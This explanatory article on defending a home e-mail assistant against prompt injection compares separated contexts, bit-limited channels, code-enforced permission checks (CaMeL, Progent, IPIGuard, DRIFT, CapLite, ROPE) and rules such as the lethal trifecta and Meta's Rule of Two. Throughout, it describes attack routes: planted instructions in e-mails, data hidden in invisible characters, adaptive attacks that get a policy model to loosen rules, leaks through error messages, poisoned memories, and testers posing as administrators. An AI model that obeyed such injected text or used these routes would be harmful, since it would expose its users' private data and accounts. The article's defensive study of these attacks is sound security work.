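Map-reduce suits the daily summary. Each e-mail gets its own quarantined completion, and the controller lists the results. An attacker can then falsify the summary of one e-mail, but can't make the assistant leave out the school's deadline or misreport another message. Processing each e-mail separately also keeps a day's mail from filling the default context.

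Planning first would let the owner ask the assistant to send today's calendar to her sister. The assistant would plan two calls, one to read the calendar and one to write to the sister at the address given in the request. An invitation in the calendar couldn't add a third call or change the recipient, but it could still change what the sister reads, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note for a similar example.

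Context minimization helps when visitors use the assistant. One completion reads a visitor's message and picks from a list of household facts, such as "bin days". The program then deletes the message and either shows the fact or has a second completion phrase it. Any attempt to make the assistant say something embarrassing never reaches the completion that writes the reply, but that completion also can't respond to anything else the visitor said.

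Some requests are hard to divide. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that answers an e-mail with whatever information the sender wants, drawn from the user's other mail. The completion that writes the reply needs both the sender's text and private messages, and its output goes to the sender. An attacker could make the model hide private data in the reply in invisible characters that even a careful user would miss. The owner can reduce the risk by choosing which message the reply may draw on, since the completion then has nothing else to leak.

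Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several patterns, and they support this with ten worked-out designs but no measurements.

### How much can pass between contexts

With placeholders, nothing from an e-mail reaches the privileged context, so decisions made there can't depend on what the e-mail says, such as whether it proposes an appointment to add to the calendar. Willison allowed an exception for answers that the controller can check against a fixed set of categories. The more an answer can express, the more an attacker who controls the quarantined completion can send through it.

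A channel with *N* possible messages carries at most log₂ *N* bits per use.

| What may pass | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or unclear | 3 | 1.6 |
| A score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 |
| A date in the coming year | 365 | 8.5 |
| A name of 30 letters or underscores | 27³⁰ | 143 |
| Free text of 500 bytes | 256⁵⁰⁰ | 4,000 |

Free text can contain a complete injection, so passing a summary to the privileged context gives up the separation. This is true even if the quarantined instruction asks only for facts, because the attack may override it. The 30-character name comes from one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' designs, in which a programming agent receives only a formal description of someone else's code. They think an injection is unlikely to survive such formatting, but 30 characters are enough for a short command.

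*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to pass. It also limits how many values can pass at once, because a long series of numbers could encode a text. A single integer of unlimited length could do the same, since about 1,200 digits can hold as much as the 500 bytes in the table. Restricting the integer to a range such as 0 to 10 prevents this.

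To make sure that an answer fits, the software can use constrained decoding. Before it picks each token, it discards all tokens that would break the format. If *A* is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a token *v* in *A* is

P′(*v*) = P(*v*) / Σ P(*u*), summed over all *u* in *A*,

and every other token has probability zero. Suppose an injection has taken over a completion that should answer "yes" or "no". The model now gives 96% to the start of a tool call, 3% to "no" and 1% to "yes". After the software discards the tool call, "no" has a probability of 75% and "yes" 25%. The answer is certain to have the right form, even though the attack may have decided which one it is.

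A program can also check the answer afterwards. *L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents with separate permissions, in which a quarantined agent reads a web page and answers one question with "yes", "no" or "unclear". The program turns any other reply, including a failure or a timeout, into "unclear". If it reported failures separately, an attacker could use them as a fourth message. If the privileged side could measure how long the answer took, the attacker could send many more distinct messages by varying the delay.

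Jacob and colleagues applied their method to three agents, including a shopping agent and a calendar agent. For the shopping agent, a quarantined completion gives each product review a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and another for relevance. The agent receives the median scores instead of the reviews, so a single hostile review has little effect. The calendar agent receives proposed meeting times only as choices from a list of time slots.

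In their more elaborate agent for fixing software bugs, a quarantined agent reads the bug report and returns the type of bug, chosen from a list, along with file and line numbers. A program translates the file numbers into file names. A planning agent uses this information to write three possible repair plans in ordinary language. A judge that has read the report then picks the best plan and returns only its number. The choice can therefore take the whole report into account, even though the judge passes on only log₂ 3 bits.

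Jacob and colleagues report that attack success fell to zero in all three cases, but they exclude attacks that only supply false information. A hostile bug report could still direct the agent to the wrong lines of a program, and the agent might damage working code. *Twin Agent* (2026) also points out the practical difficulty that the quarantined side has to compress everything it reads into the permitted form, although the next decision may require only a small part of it.

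The same counting works for secrets on their way out. In another example from *L3M*, one agent can read a project's private files but has no internet connection, and it sends questions to a second agent that can search the web but has no private files. If *S* stands for the files, *M* for all the messages, *E* for everything the second agent sends out and *Z* for public information, then

I(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ I(*S*; *M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits,

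where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another and *k* is the fixed total length of the messages in bytes. However much the second agent sends, it can't reveal more about the files than it received. The length has to be fixed because a varying length would itself carry information, and the agents must have no other connection, such as a shared folder. L3M does not yet enforce such a limit.

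Such a limit protects large secrets better than small ones. A 50-byte search query can carry 400 bits, which is a negligible part of a large program's source code, but the alarm code takes only 13.3 bits. Therefore, no completion can safely combine the alarm code with a message to the outside.

### How separation comes undone

A design that calls for separate contexts can still pass text between them through a convenience feature, most likely chat history. The controller displays the summary on the owner's screen, and the chat program saves the displayed text. If the program builds the next privileged context from this saved conversation, that context will contain the stranger's words instead of $VAR2. The program needs two records, one for the screen and one with placeholders for the model.

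Long-term memory has the same effect with a delay. Suppose a quarantined completion records that the plumber prefers a certain bank account, and the assistant adds all its notes to every context. An injection could then remain in the notes for weeks before the owner asks for a payment and it takes effect. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a study of programs such as OpenClaw, found that all parts of these programs run with the same permissions on the computer, including the part that writes memories. A fault in one part can therefore affect the rest, even if their contexts are separate.

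Files can also carry secrets into a new context. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes agents that store passwords in plain text in their own settings and logs. A later, harmless request to read the recent log brings the password into the new context. Removing the alarm code from the system prompt would achieve little if the assistant could open the file where the program stores it.

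The user may also copy a sentence from a summary into her next request, and the privileged side will treat it as her own words. Willison's pattern assumes that everything the user types is trustworthy, and he warns that an attacker might use the summary to persuade the user to copy something.

Error messages can carry a sender's text into the privileged context, which is easy to overlook. If a program can't open an attachment, its error message may include the file name, which the sender chose. Subject lines and display names carry the same risk because the sender chooses them too. The privileged context should receive only a fixed code, such as "attachment failed", while the details go to the owner's screen.

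A model's summary can pass on an attack even when the program deletes the original text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a medical chatbot that removes the patient's message before it writes a diagnosis but keeps its own summary of the symptoms. An injection in the message could survive in that summary. They suggest deleting the summary too, or forcing it into a fixed format without free text.

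Finally, a developer may relax the rules to make the assistant more capable. In Xu and colleagues' defence, the model commits to its write calls before it reads any tool results. When the researchers let it add write calls afterwards, 53 of 7,432 attacks (0.7%) succeeded, compared with none under the original rule. The rate was low because code still checked the recipients, amounts and other key values. The successful attacks used values already in the user's request.

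To look for such routes, the owner can put a different random word in each of several test e-mails and search every privileged context for those words. A match proves that text is getting through. The search can miss text that a model has rephrased, so the owner should also trace in the code where each part of the context comes from.

### What remains possible, and what it costs

Separation does not make the quarantined completion more likely to be true. A stranger's e-mail can still produce a summary that falsely says the water will be off tomorrow or presents a fraudulent invoice as genuine. A typed answer can also be wrong, and even a single wrong bit matters if the question was whether to pay. The owner may trust such an answer more than the e-mail itself because it comes from her own assistant. Displaying the sender's address, taken directly from the mail program, next to each summary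 would at least remind her whose claims she is reading.

The number of extra completions depends on how many times the privileged side produces output. An undivided assistant can summarize an e-mail in two completions, one to request the e-mail and one to write the summary. Willison's sequence takes four, three of them from the privileged side. If the privileged side writes the whole plan at once, two completions are enough.

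A rough calculation for twelve e-mails of 300 tokens each shows how this affects speed. The undivided assistant reads its 500 tokens of instructions twice, once to request the mail and again with the mail. The divided one reads them once, then runs twelve quarantined completions with 100 tokens of instructions each. Both write 30 tokens to start the process and 240 tokens of summaries. The reading and writing speeds are invented but plausible for a home computer, and the software doesn't reuse earlier work.

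| | Undivided | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | 2 | 13 |
| Tokens read | 4,600 | 5,300 |
| Tokens written | 270 | 270 |
| Time at 500 tokens read and 30 written per second | 18.2 seconds | 19.6 seconds |

Thirteen completions take only 8% longer than two because each is short. The delay grows if the privileged side has to plan again after every result, or if a small model produces a faulty plan and has to start over.

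Xu and colleagues found that token use can vary widely between defences. Their own defence used an average of 17,100 tokens per episode, while CaMeL used 93,700 with the same models. The undefended agent used 28,000, partly because it completed more ordinary tasks (59.4%, compared with 28.1% for the agent with their defence). They measured tokens rather than time, so the effect on waiting time will depend on the computer.

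Running separate contexts takes little extra memory if both sides use the same model. The program loads the weights once, however many contexts it runs, while a second 8-billion-parameter model would need another 4 GB. Each context needs working memory for its tokens, about 0.13 MB per token at 16 bits for a model built like Llama-3.1-8B. The undivided assistant's 4,100-token context therefore needs some 540 MB. A quarantined context with one e-mail needs about 55 MB, which the program can free before it starts on the next e-mail.

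## Permissions enforced in code

Separate contexts keep a stranger's text away from the completion that can call tools. But if the owner asks the assistant to send her phone number to the address in the plumber's e-mail, a quarantined completion still supplies that address. The system must then decide whether the message may go there. An attacker can try to persuade a model to allow it, but the e-mail's wording can't change the result when ordinary code checks the address against a rule.

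### A checkpoint between the model and the tool

A tool call is only text until a program runs the function it names, so that program can inspect every call first. Security engineers call such a checkpoint a reference monitor. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the three conditions J. P. Anderson set for a reference monitor in 1972: it must check every action, be tamperproof, and be small enough to verify. An instruction in a system prompt meets none of these conditions, because the model may overlook it, other text in the context can weaken it, and nobody can verify how a model with 8 billion parameters will respond to it.

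OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorized. For example, the household assistant's mail password lets it send any message to anyone, but the owner has authorized only the message she just asked for.

A fixed list of four family addresses would be a reference monitor, but it would also stop her from writing to the plumber, so her permissions need to change with each request. The research systems CaMeL, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT use a language model to work out what each request requires.

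### Four systems that rely on the model's plans

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, builds on the pattern of privileged and quarantined contexts. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged completion receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. In the plumber example, the program fetches the e-mail, has a quarantined completion extract the address and passes it to the sending function. Because the interpreter has recorded that the address came from an e-mail, it can block the message or ask the owner if a policy allows only trusted recipients.

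People have to write and maintain those policies, which makes Willison nervous. He also notes a privacy advantage. The privileged model, which writes the program, never receives the mail's contents, so it could be hosted while a small local model reads the mail. The provider would still receive the owner's requests.

In Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, the model writes a privilege policy, which is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. One rule might allow the sending tool only with Anna's address as the recipient. Code checks every call and blocks any that matches no rule. After a tool result comes in, the model can propose a new policy. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a change from *P* to *P*′ is safe when

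A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*),

because it only removes permissions. A program for solving logical formulas checks this. Safe changes take effect automatically, while any expansion needs approval. Only 6% of the updates in one set of tests were expansions, so a person would not have to approve many.

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model draw up a graph of tool calls before it reads any data. The graph shows which calls depend on the results of others, and some arguments can stay open until those results arrive. Later the model may add read calls but no write calls. This leaves a gap when the injected instruction uses the same tool as the user's task, for example when a bill contains a different account number. IPIGuard therefore lets the model make a pretend call that follows the injected instruction, and returns a fake success message. This is meant to get the model to fill in the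 real call correctly, but it again relies on the model's behaviour.

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model plan a sequence of functions and write a checklist for their arguments. The system automatically allows extra read calls. If the agent proposes a riskier call outside the plan, a model judges whether the call fits the user's request. In a separate completion, a model checks tool results for conflicting instructions, and a program removes them.

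| System | What the model writes | What code enforces |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A program | Policies, written by people, on where data may go |
| Progent | A privilege policy | The policy, before every tool call |
| IPIGuard | A graph of tool calls | No write calls outside the graph |
| DRIFT | A function sequence and an argument checklist | Both, unless a model approves a departure |

These defenses worked well in their original tests, which were mostly on large hosted models. Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, even though the software approved every expansion automatically. DRIFT reduced it from 30.7% to 1.4% with GPT-4o-mini. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection of the kinds it is meant to stop succeeded.

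### What small models write

Xu and colleagues ran all four systems on their 15 open-weight models, using the same model for every role within a system. The table also includes their own defence, CapLite, described in the next part.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Models with no successful attack | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
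| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 0 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 1 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 2 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 4 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 12 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 15 | 17,100 |

In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the model's output determines what is allowed, so a mistake by the model can let an attack through. In CaMeL, people write the policies and the model's output determines which program runs, so a mistake usually makes the task fail.

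Progent's policies were often both too loose and too strict. They let through 676 attacks, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. Larger models did not write better policies. Progent cut successful attacks by slightly more than half on both Qwen3-1.7B (from 63 to 28) and Qwen3-32B (from 278 to 132). On Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded more often with a defence (38 times with Progent and 71 with IPIGuard) than without one (33 times).

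DRIFT's four models without a successful attack completed fewer than 10% of tasks under attack, so their zeros reflect inaction.

CaMeL's policies held in almost all cases, and 17 of its 20 failures occurred on one model, LFM2.5-2.6B. But on eight models, more than 15% of episodes ended without a program that could run. The figure was 68% for Granite 4.2 8B because the model returned no code. In a simple Slack task, Qwen3-1.7B attempted a completion 30 times without running any tools.

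Xu and colleagues conclude that small models can't be trusted to write their own defences. The results support this for policies and plans that decide what is allowed, but for CaMeL it depends on the model. Gemma 4 12B failed to produce a working program in only 3.3% of episodes. With CaMeL, it completed 55.5% of tasks under attack and no attack succeeded. It completed 63.4% undefended and 42.0% with CapLite.

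Xu and colleagues also adapted their competitors' software themselves, ran each configuration once, and switched off the models' reasoning, though reasoning might have helped the models write programs. An owner who reviewed Progent's expansions might stop some of the 676 attacks. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, manual approval reduced attack success to zero.

### How CapLite decides

In CapLite, the model proposes tool calls and ordinary code decides whether they may run. The code takes its rules from each tool's existing description and its permitted values from the user's request.

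1. Code classifies the tools. A tool is read-only if its name and description both begin with verbs such as "get" or "search", and a write tool if either begins with a verb such as "send" or "delete". The software refuses to run any tool it can't classify.
2. Code classifies the arguments. Recipients, amounts, accounts, file identifiers and similar values are *authority arguments*, because they decide whom or what a call affects. Message text, dates and choices from a fixed list are not. A web address always counts as an authority argument, even in a read-only tool.
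3. Code collects the values in the request, including e-mail addresses, numbers, quoted strings and every phrase of up to eight tokens.
4. The Planner, a completion that reads only the request and the tool descriptions, commits to a list of calls. It can leave arguments open, but no later step can add a write call.
5. The Reader, another completion, looks up information with up to ten read calls.
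6. For each open argument, code extracts possible values from the results. The Binder, a completion under constrained decoding, picks one of them. The Composer writes free text, such as the body of a message.
7. The Mediator, which is ordinary code, checks each write call and either runs it or stops.
8. The Reporter, a last completion, answers the user.

Let *W* be the committed list of write calls and *G* the set of values in the request. The Mediator runs a write call only if it is the next one in *W* and each of its authority arguments *a* satisfies

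*a* ∈ *G*.

The match must be exact, so a request that mentions 100 euros does not permit a payment of 1 euro. The only exception is a value that the user confirms. Both *W* and *G* are fixed before any completion reads an e-mail, so nothing in the e-mail can change them. Xu and colleagues call this guarantee *write integrity*.

### Sending one message under attack

Suppose the owner signs in and types, "Find out when the school wants the form back and tell anna@example.org." Her inbox contains the school's e-mail and one from a stranger that includes an injected instruction to send a bank letter to the stranger's address. The assistant fetches both e-mails.

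| Step | What it reads | What it does | What the stranger can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Request and tool descriptions | Commits to one message to Anna, with the text left open | Nothing |
| Reader | Request, planned message and mail | Fetches messages | Which messages it fetches |
| Composer | Request and fetched mail | Writes the text for Anna | The text |
| Mediator | The finished call | Finds Anna's address in the request and sends the message | Nothing |
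| Reporter | Fetched mail | Tells the owner what it found | The answer |

The injection may well take over the Reader. If the Reader then tries to call the sending tool, the software blocks the call, because only read calls may run at this stage. The Reader could still fetch the bank letter, and the Composer could copy it into the message. Anna would then receive a letter not meant for her, but the stranger would receive nothing. The protection would be much weaker if the owner had asked the assistant to reply to the stranger, because the stranger's address would then be in the request.

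If she had typed "tell my sister" instead of an address, the Mediator would have no address to match. The assistant could find one in her address book, but it would have to ask her to confirm it because the address would come from a tool result. If a request contains two addresses and the Planner leaves the recipient open, an injection could make the Binder choose the wrong one, and the Mediator would accept it because both are in *G*.

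Xu and colleagues traced one banking episode under attack through six systems, all running Qwen3-8B. The user wanted to change a password, and the attacker wanted money. The undefended agent and DRIFT sent the money. Progent blocked the transfer, IPIGuard never made one, and CaMeL stopped with an empty answer. CapLite changed the password and sent no money.

### What CapLite gains and loses

None of the 13,935 attacks in the main experiment succeeded against CapLite. CapLite also withstood 7,432 attacks that named the tools to call, 168 that tried to make the Reader open the attacker's web address, and 104 in which the attacker planted a record matching the user's description of a real one. The planted-record attacks succeeded against the undefended agent 49 times.

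Because the guarantee follows from the code, these zeros mainly show that the program works as designed. A separate audit of 25,452 episodes found no write call that broke the rules.

CapLite also reduces the number of tasks the models complete. Under attack, they completed 29.0% of tasks with CapLite and 50.2% undefended, and the gap was wider without attacks. Without an attack, tasks failed most often because the small models planned poorly. In 43% of the failed tasks, the committed write calls were wrong or missing, and in 38% nothing blocked the plan but the task still failed. Another 8% failed because CapLite required a confirmation that nobody in the experiment could give. A fixed plan also can't repeat an action for every item it finds, such as declining all of next week's invitations, whereas a CaMeL program can.

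On average, CapLite roughly matched CaMeL's utility under attack while using less than a fifth of the tokens. To see which parts of CapLite matter, Xu and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time and tested the results on eight of the models.

| Version | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Successful attacks out of 7,432 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete CapLite | 25.6% | 26.1% | 0 |
| No Mediator | 31.2% | 29.6% | 106 |
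| Planner can add write calls after reading | 27.7% | 27.0% | 53 |
| Binder writes values freely | 23.6% | 24.5% | 0 |
| No Reporter | 12.5% | 11.0% | 0 |

Without any defence, 1,258 attacks succeeded on these models. The version without a Mediator stopped 92% of them, mostly because the Planner had fixed its write calls before any text from an attacker arrived. The Mediator stopped the rest but lowered utility under attack by 3.5 percentage points.

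### What an attacker can still change

Write integrity does not protect the answer on the owner's screen. In one travel task, a hotel review contained an instruction to include a certain sentence in the final answer, and Gemma 4 12B followed it while running with CapLite. Progent and IPIGuard did not prevent this either. The text of messages is also unprotected, so Anna could receive a false deadline or a link to a fraudulent page from the owner's real address. An attacker can also change dates and times. For example, a hostile e-mail could cause the assistant to move a dentist's appointment to the wrong day, but not to invite a stranger.

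Classifying tools by verb requires accurate tool descriptions. A function named "get_bill" that also pays the bill would count as a read call. This method classified all 74 tools in AgentDojo correctly, but Xu and colleagues tested CapLite on no other benchmark, so developers who use other tools should check the classes by hand.

Confirmation requests shift the decision to the owner, who may be tired or in a hurry. Willison warns that people who have to approve too many actions start saying yes to everything. A useful confirmation would show the full address and where it came from, in this case an e-mail, because "Send message to the plumber?" leaves out the detail she needs to check.

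Xu and colleagues considered skipping some confirmations by trusting any record whose description matched the request. They rejected the idea after planted records succeeded in 23 of 103 episodes, because a matching description does not show who created the record.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) decides whether to accept a piece of data using evidence of who created it. If the owner refers to the school's e-mail, ROPE can accept an address from a message that the mail system has authenticated as the school's, but not from an unauthenticated message that names the school as its sender. On AgentDyn, the benchmark with longer tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of tasks under ROPE when there was no attack, compared with 46.7% undefended, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time under ROPE.

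ROPE chooses the rule for each request using a language model that reads only trusted text. An attacker can't influence this choice, but a small model might still choose badly, as many did when writing Progent's policies. ROPE would also offer little protection if someone broke into the school's real mail account.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most published results for these systems come from fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that spotlighting and detectors also looked strong against fixed attacks until attackers adapted to them.

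The model that updates Progent's policy is an obvious target. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool result may lead this model to loosen the rules. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack to do this, presenting the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already authorized. They tested it on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, with Qwen2.5-7B both running the agent and writing the policies. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

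| Environment | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Outside Workspace, where no attack worked even without a defence, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 6.4%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 4.0% of the time.

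The adaptive attack may have done worse because it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its friendlier wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They wrote one attack by hand instead of using an automated search, a method that has broken many other defences. They also did not try to reach the attacker's goal using only calls that the policy already allowed. Their results have not been peer-reviewed, and they describe them as a single preliminary data point. Utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many completions per task.

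CaMeL's developers found ways to leak information past its interpreter, according to Narisetty and colleagues. For example, an attacker can set up an error that occurs only if a private value meets some condition, so whether the program stops reveals something about that value.

CapLite leaves an adaptive attacker fewer options. With better wording, the attacker may control the Reader every time, but still can't add a recipient to a request the owner has already typed. The attacker's best targets are the message text, the dates, the final answer and the owner who confirms an address, because CapLite doesn't protect them.

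### Limits set by the computer and the network

All these systems inspect tool calls. An agent with command-line access can get around them, because one permitted command can start a program that does almost anything. The operating system and the network can still restrict what that program reaches.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) draws on six months of attacks on AI agents by the company's security testers. They kept finding agents that anyone on the internal network could use, tools that could run arbitrary code, unrestricted outbound connections and readable passwords. Developers had most often tried to prevent misuse with a system prompt, sometimes adding a second model as a judge. The testers got past both, for example by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system.

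Their recommendations translate to the household assistant as follows:

- *Access control.* The tablet should require a login for anything beyond public household facts, and the assistant should have only the permissions of the person using it.
- *Least privilege.* If the owner only wants summaries, the program should not load the sending tool at all.
- *Sandboxing.* The assistant should run in an isolated environment that can't read the rest of the computer. It should be able to write only to a folder from which nothing runs, since an attacker who can change a start-up file can have another program execute it later.
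- *Blocked outbound traffic.* A firewall should refuse every connection except to the mail server.
- *Credentials outside the model's reach.* A separate program should hold the mail password and use it when a permitted call arrives.

A list of permitted commands gives less protection than it appears to. NVIDIA gives the example of a command that installs software packages, which many coding agents need. If an attacker chooses the package, permitting that command amounts to permitting any program.

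Blocking connections made the testers' work slower and less reliable, but did not stop them from obtaining secrets. When they couldn't send passwords out over the network, they persuaded agents to reveal them in the chat. An attacker can also use the household assistant's connection to the mail server to send out private data in an ordinary message. A firewall that permits mail would let through a stolen bank letter as well as a reminder for Anna, so the owner still needs a check on recipients. That check would not help, though, if an injected program could open its own connection.

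Apple has built checkpoints of this kind into the software that apps use to run its models. *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, a developer's blog post on the company's 2026 security talk, describes two hooks, where developers can insert their own code. The ".onToolCall" hook runs after the model outputs a tool call but before the tool starts. If the developer's code raises an error, the tool never runs. The ".historyTransform" hook runs before each completion and can replace private data with a placeholder or put markers around untrusted text.

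Apple guarantees that the hook runs, but the developer decides what it checks. The hook can create a security boundary if its code compares a recipient with a list, but not if it relies on another model to assess whether the call seems reasonable. Developers who use open-weight models can get the same effect by sending every tool call through a single function of their own.

Apple assigns a risk level to actions that apps offer to Siri, based on what each action does, and the system is more likely to ask for confirmation when an action deletes or shares something. Developers can make the rules for using an action on a locked device stricter than Apple's minimum, but not looser.

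### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

People who combine ready-made tools may not be able to check every tool argument in code. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers them a simpler test, which is whether an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker can steal data from an agent with all three, and removing any one prevents this kind of theft. Images and clickable links count as external communication.

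Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea from data theft to harmful actions. Its example is an e-mail assistant much like the owner's. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent should do no more than two of these things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

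| Use of the household assistant | Untrusted input | Private data | Changes or messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering visitors about bin days | Yes | No | No |
| Summarizing mail on the owner's phone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sending messages the owner dictates, without reading mail | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saving recipes from the web in a shared folder | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reading mail and sending replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

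Under Meta's rule, only the last use needs supervision. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* that the combination in the fourth row is also unsafe, because an assistant that reads untrusted input and can change things can do harm without any private data. A hostile recipe page could make the assistant overwrite everything in the shared folder. He added that an exception for this case would spoil the rule's simplicity.

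Even the setup in the second row allows some harm, since a stranger's e-mail can still make the summary false. In a response titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the security blogger mbgsec nevertheless welcomed Meta's plain statement that prompt injection is an unsolved weakness of all language models.

Applying the rule to one session at a time can also miss untrusted text saved in an earlier session. Apple's talk describes a timer with an optional label. An injection can write text into the label, and when the user later asks for a list of timers, that text enters a new context. The later session then contains an attacker's text, even though it appears to involve only the user's own timers. To apply the rule correctly, a program must record which saved text came from untrusted sources and keep treating it as untrusted in every later session.

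The rule is also sometimes stricter than necessary, because it considers only whether an agent can send messages, not where they can go. With CapLite, the assistant has all three properties when it reads the school's e-mail and writes to Anna. The Mediator lets it send the message without supervision because the owner typed the address herself.
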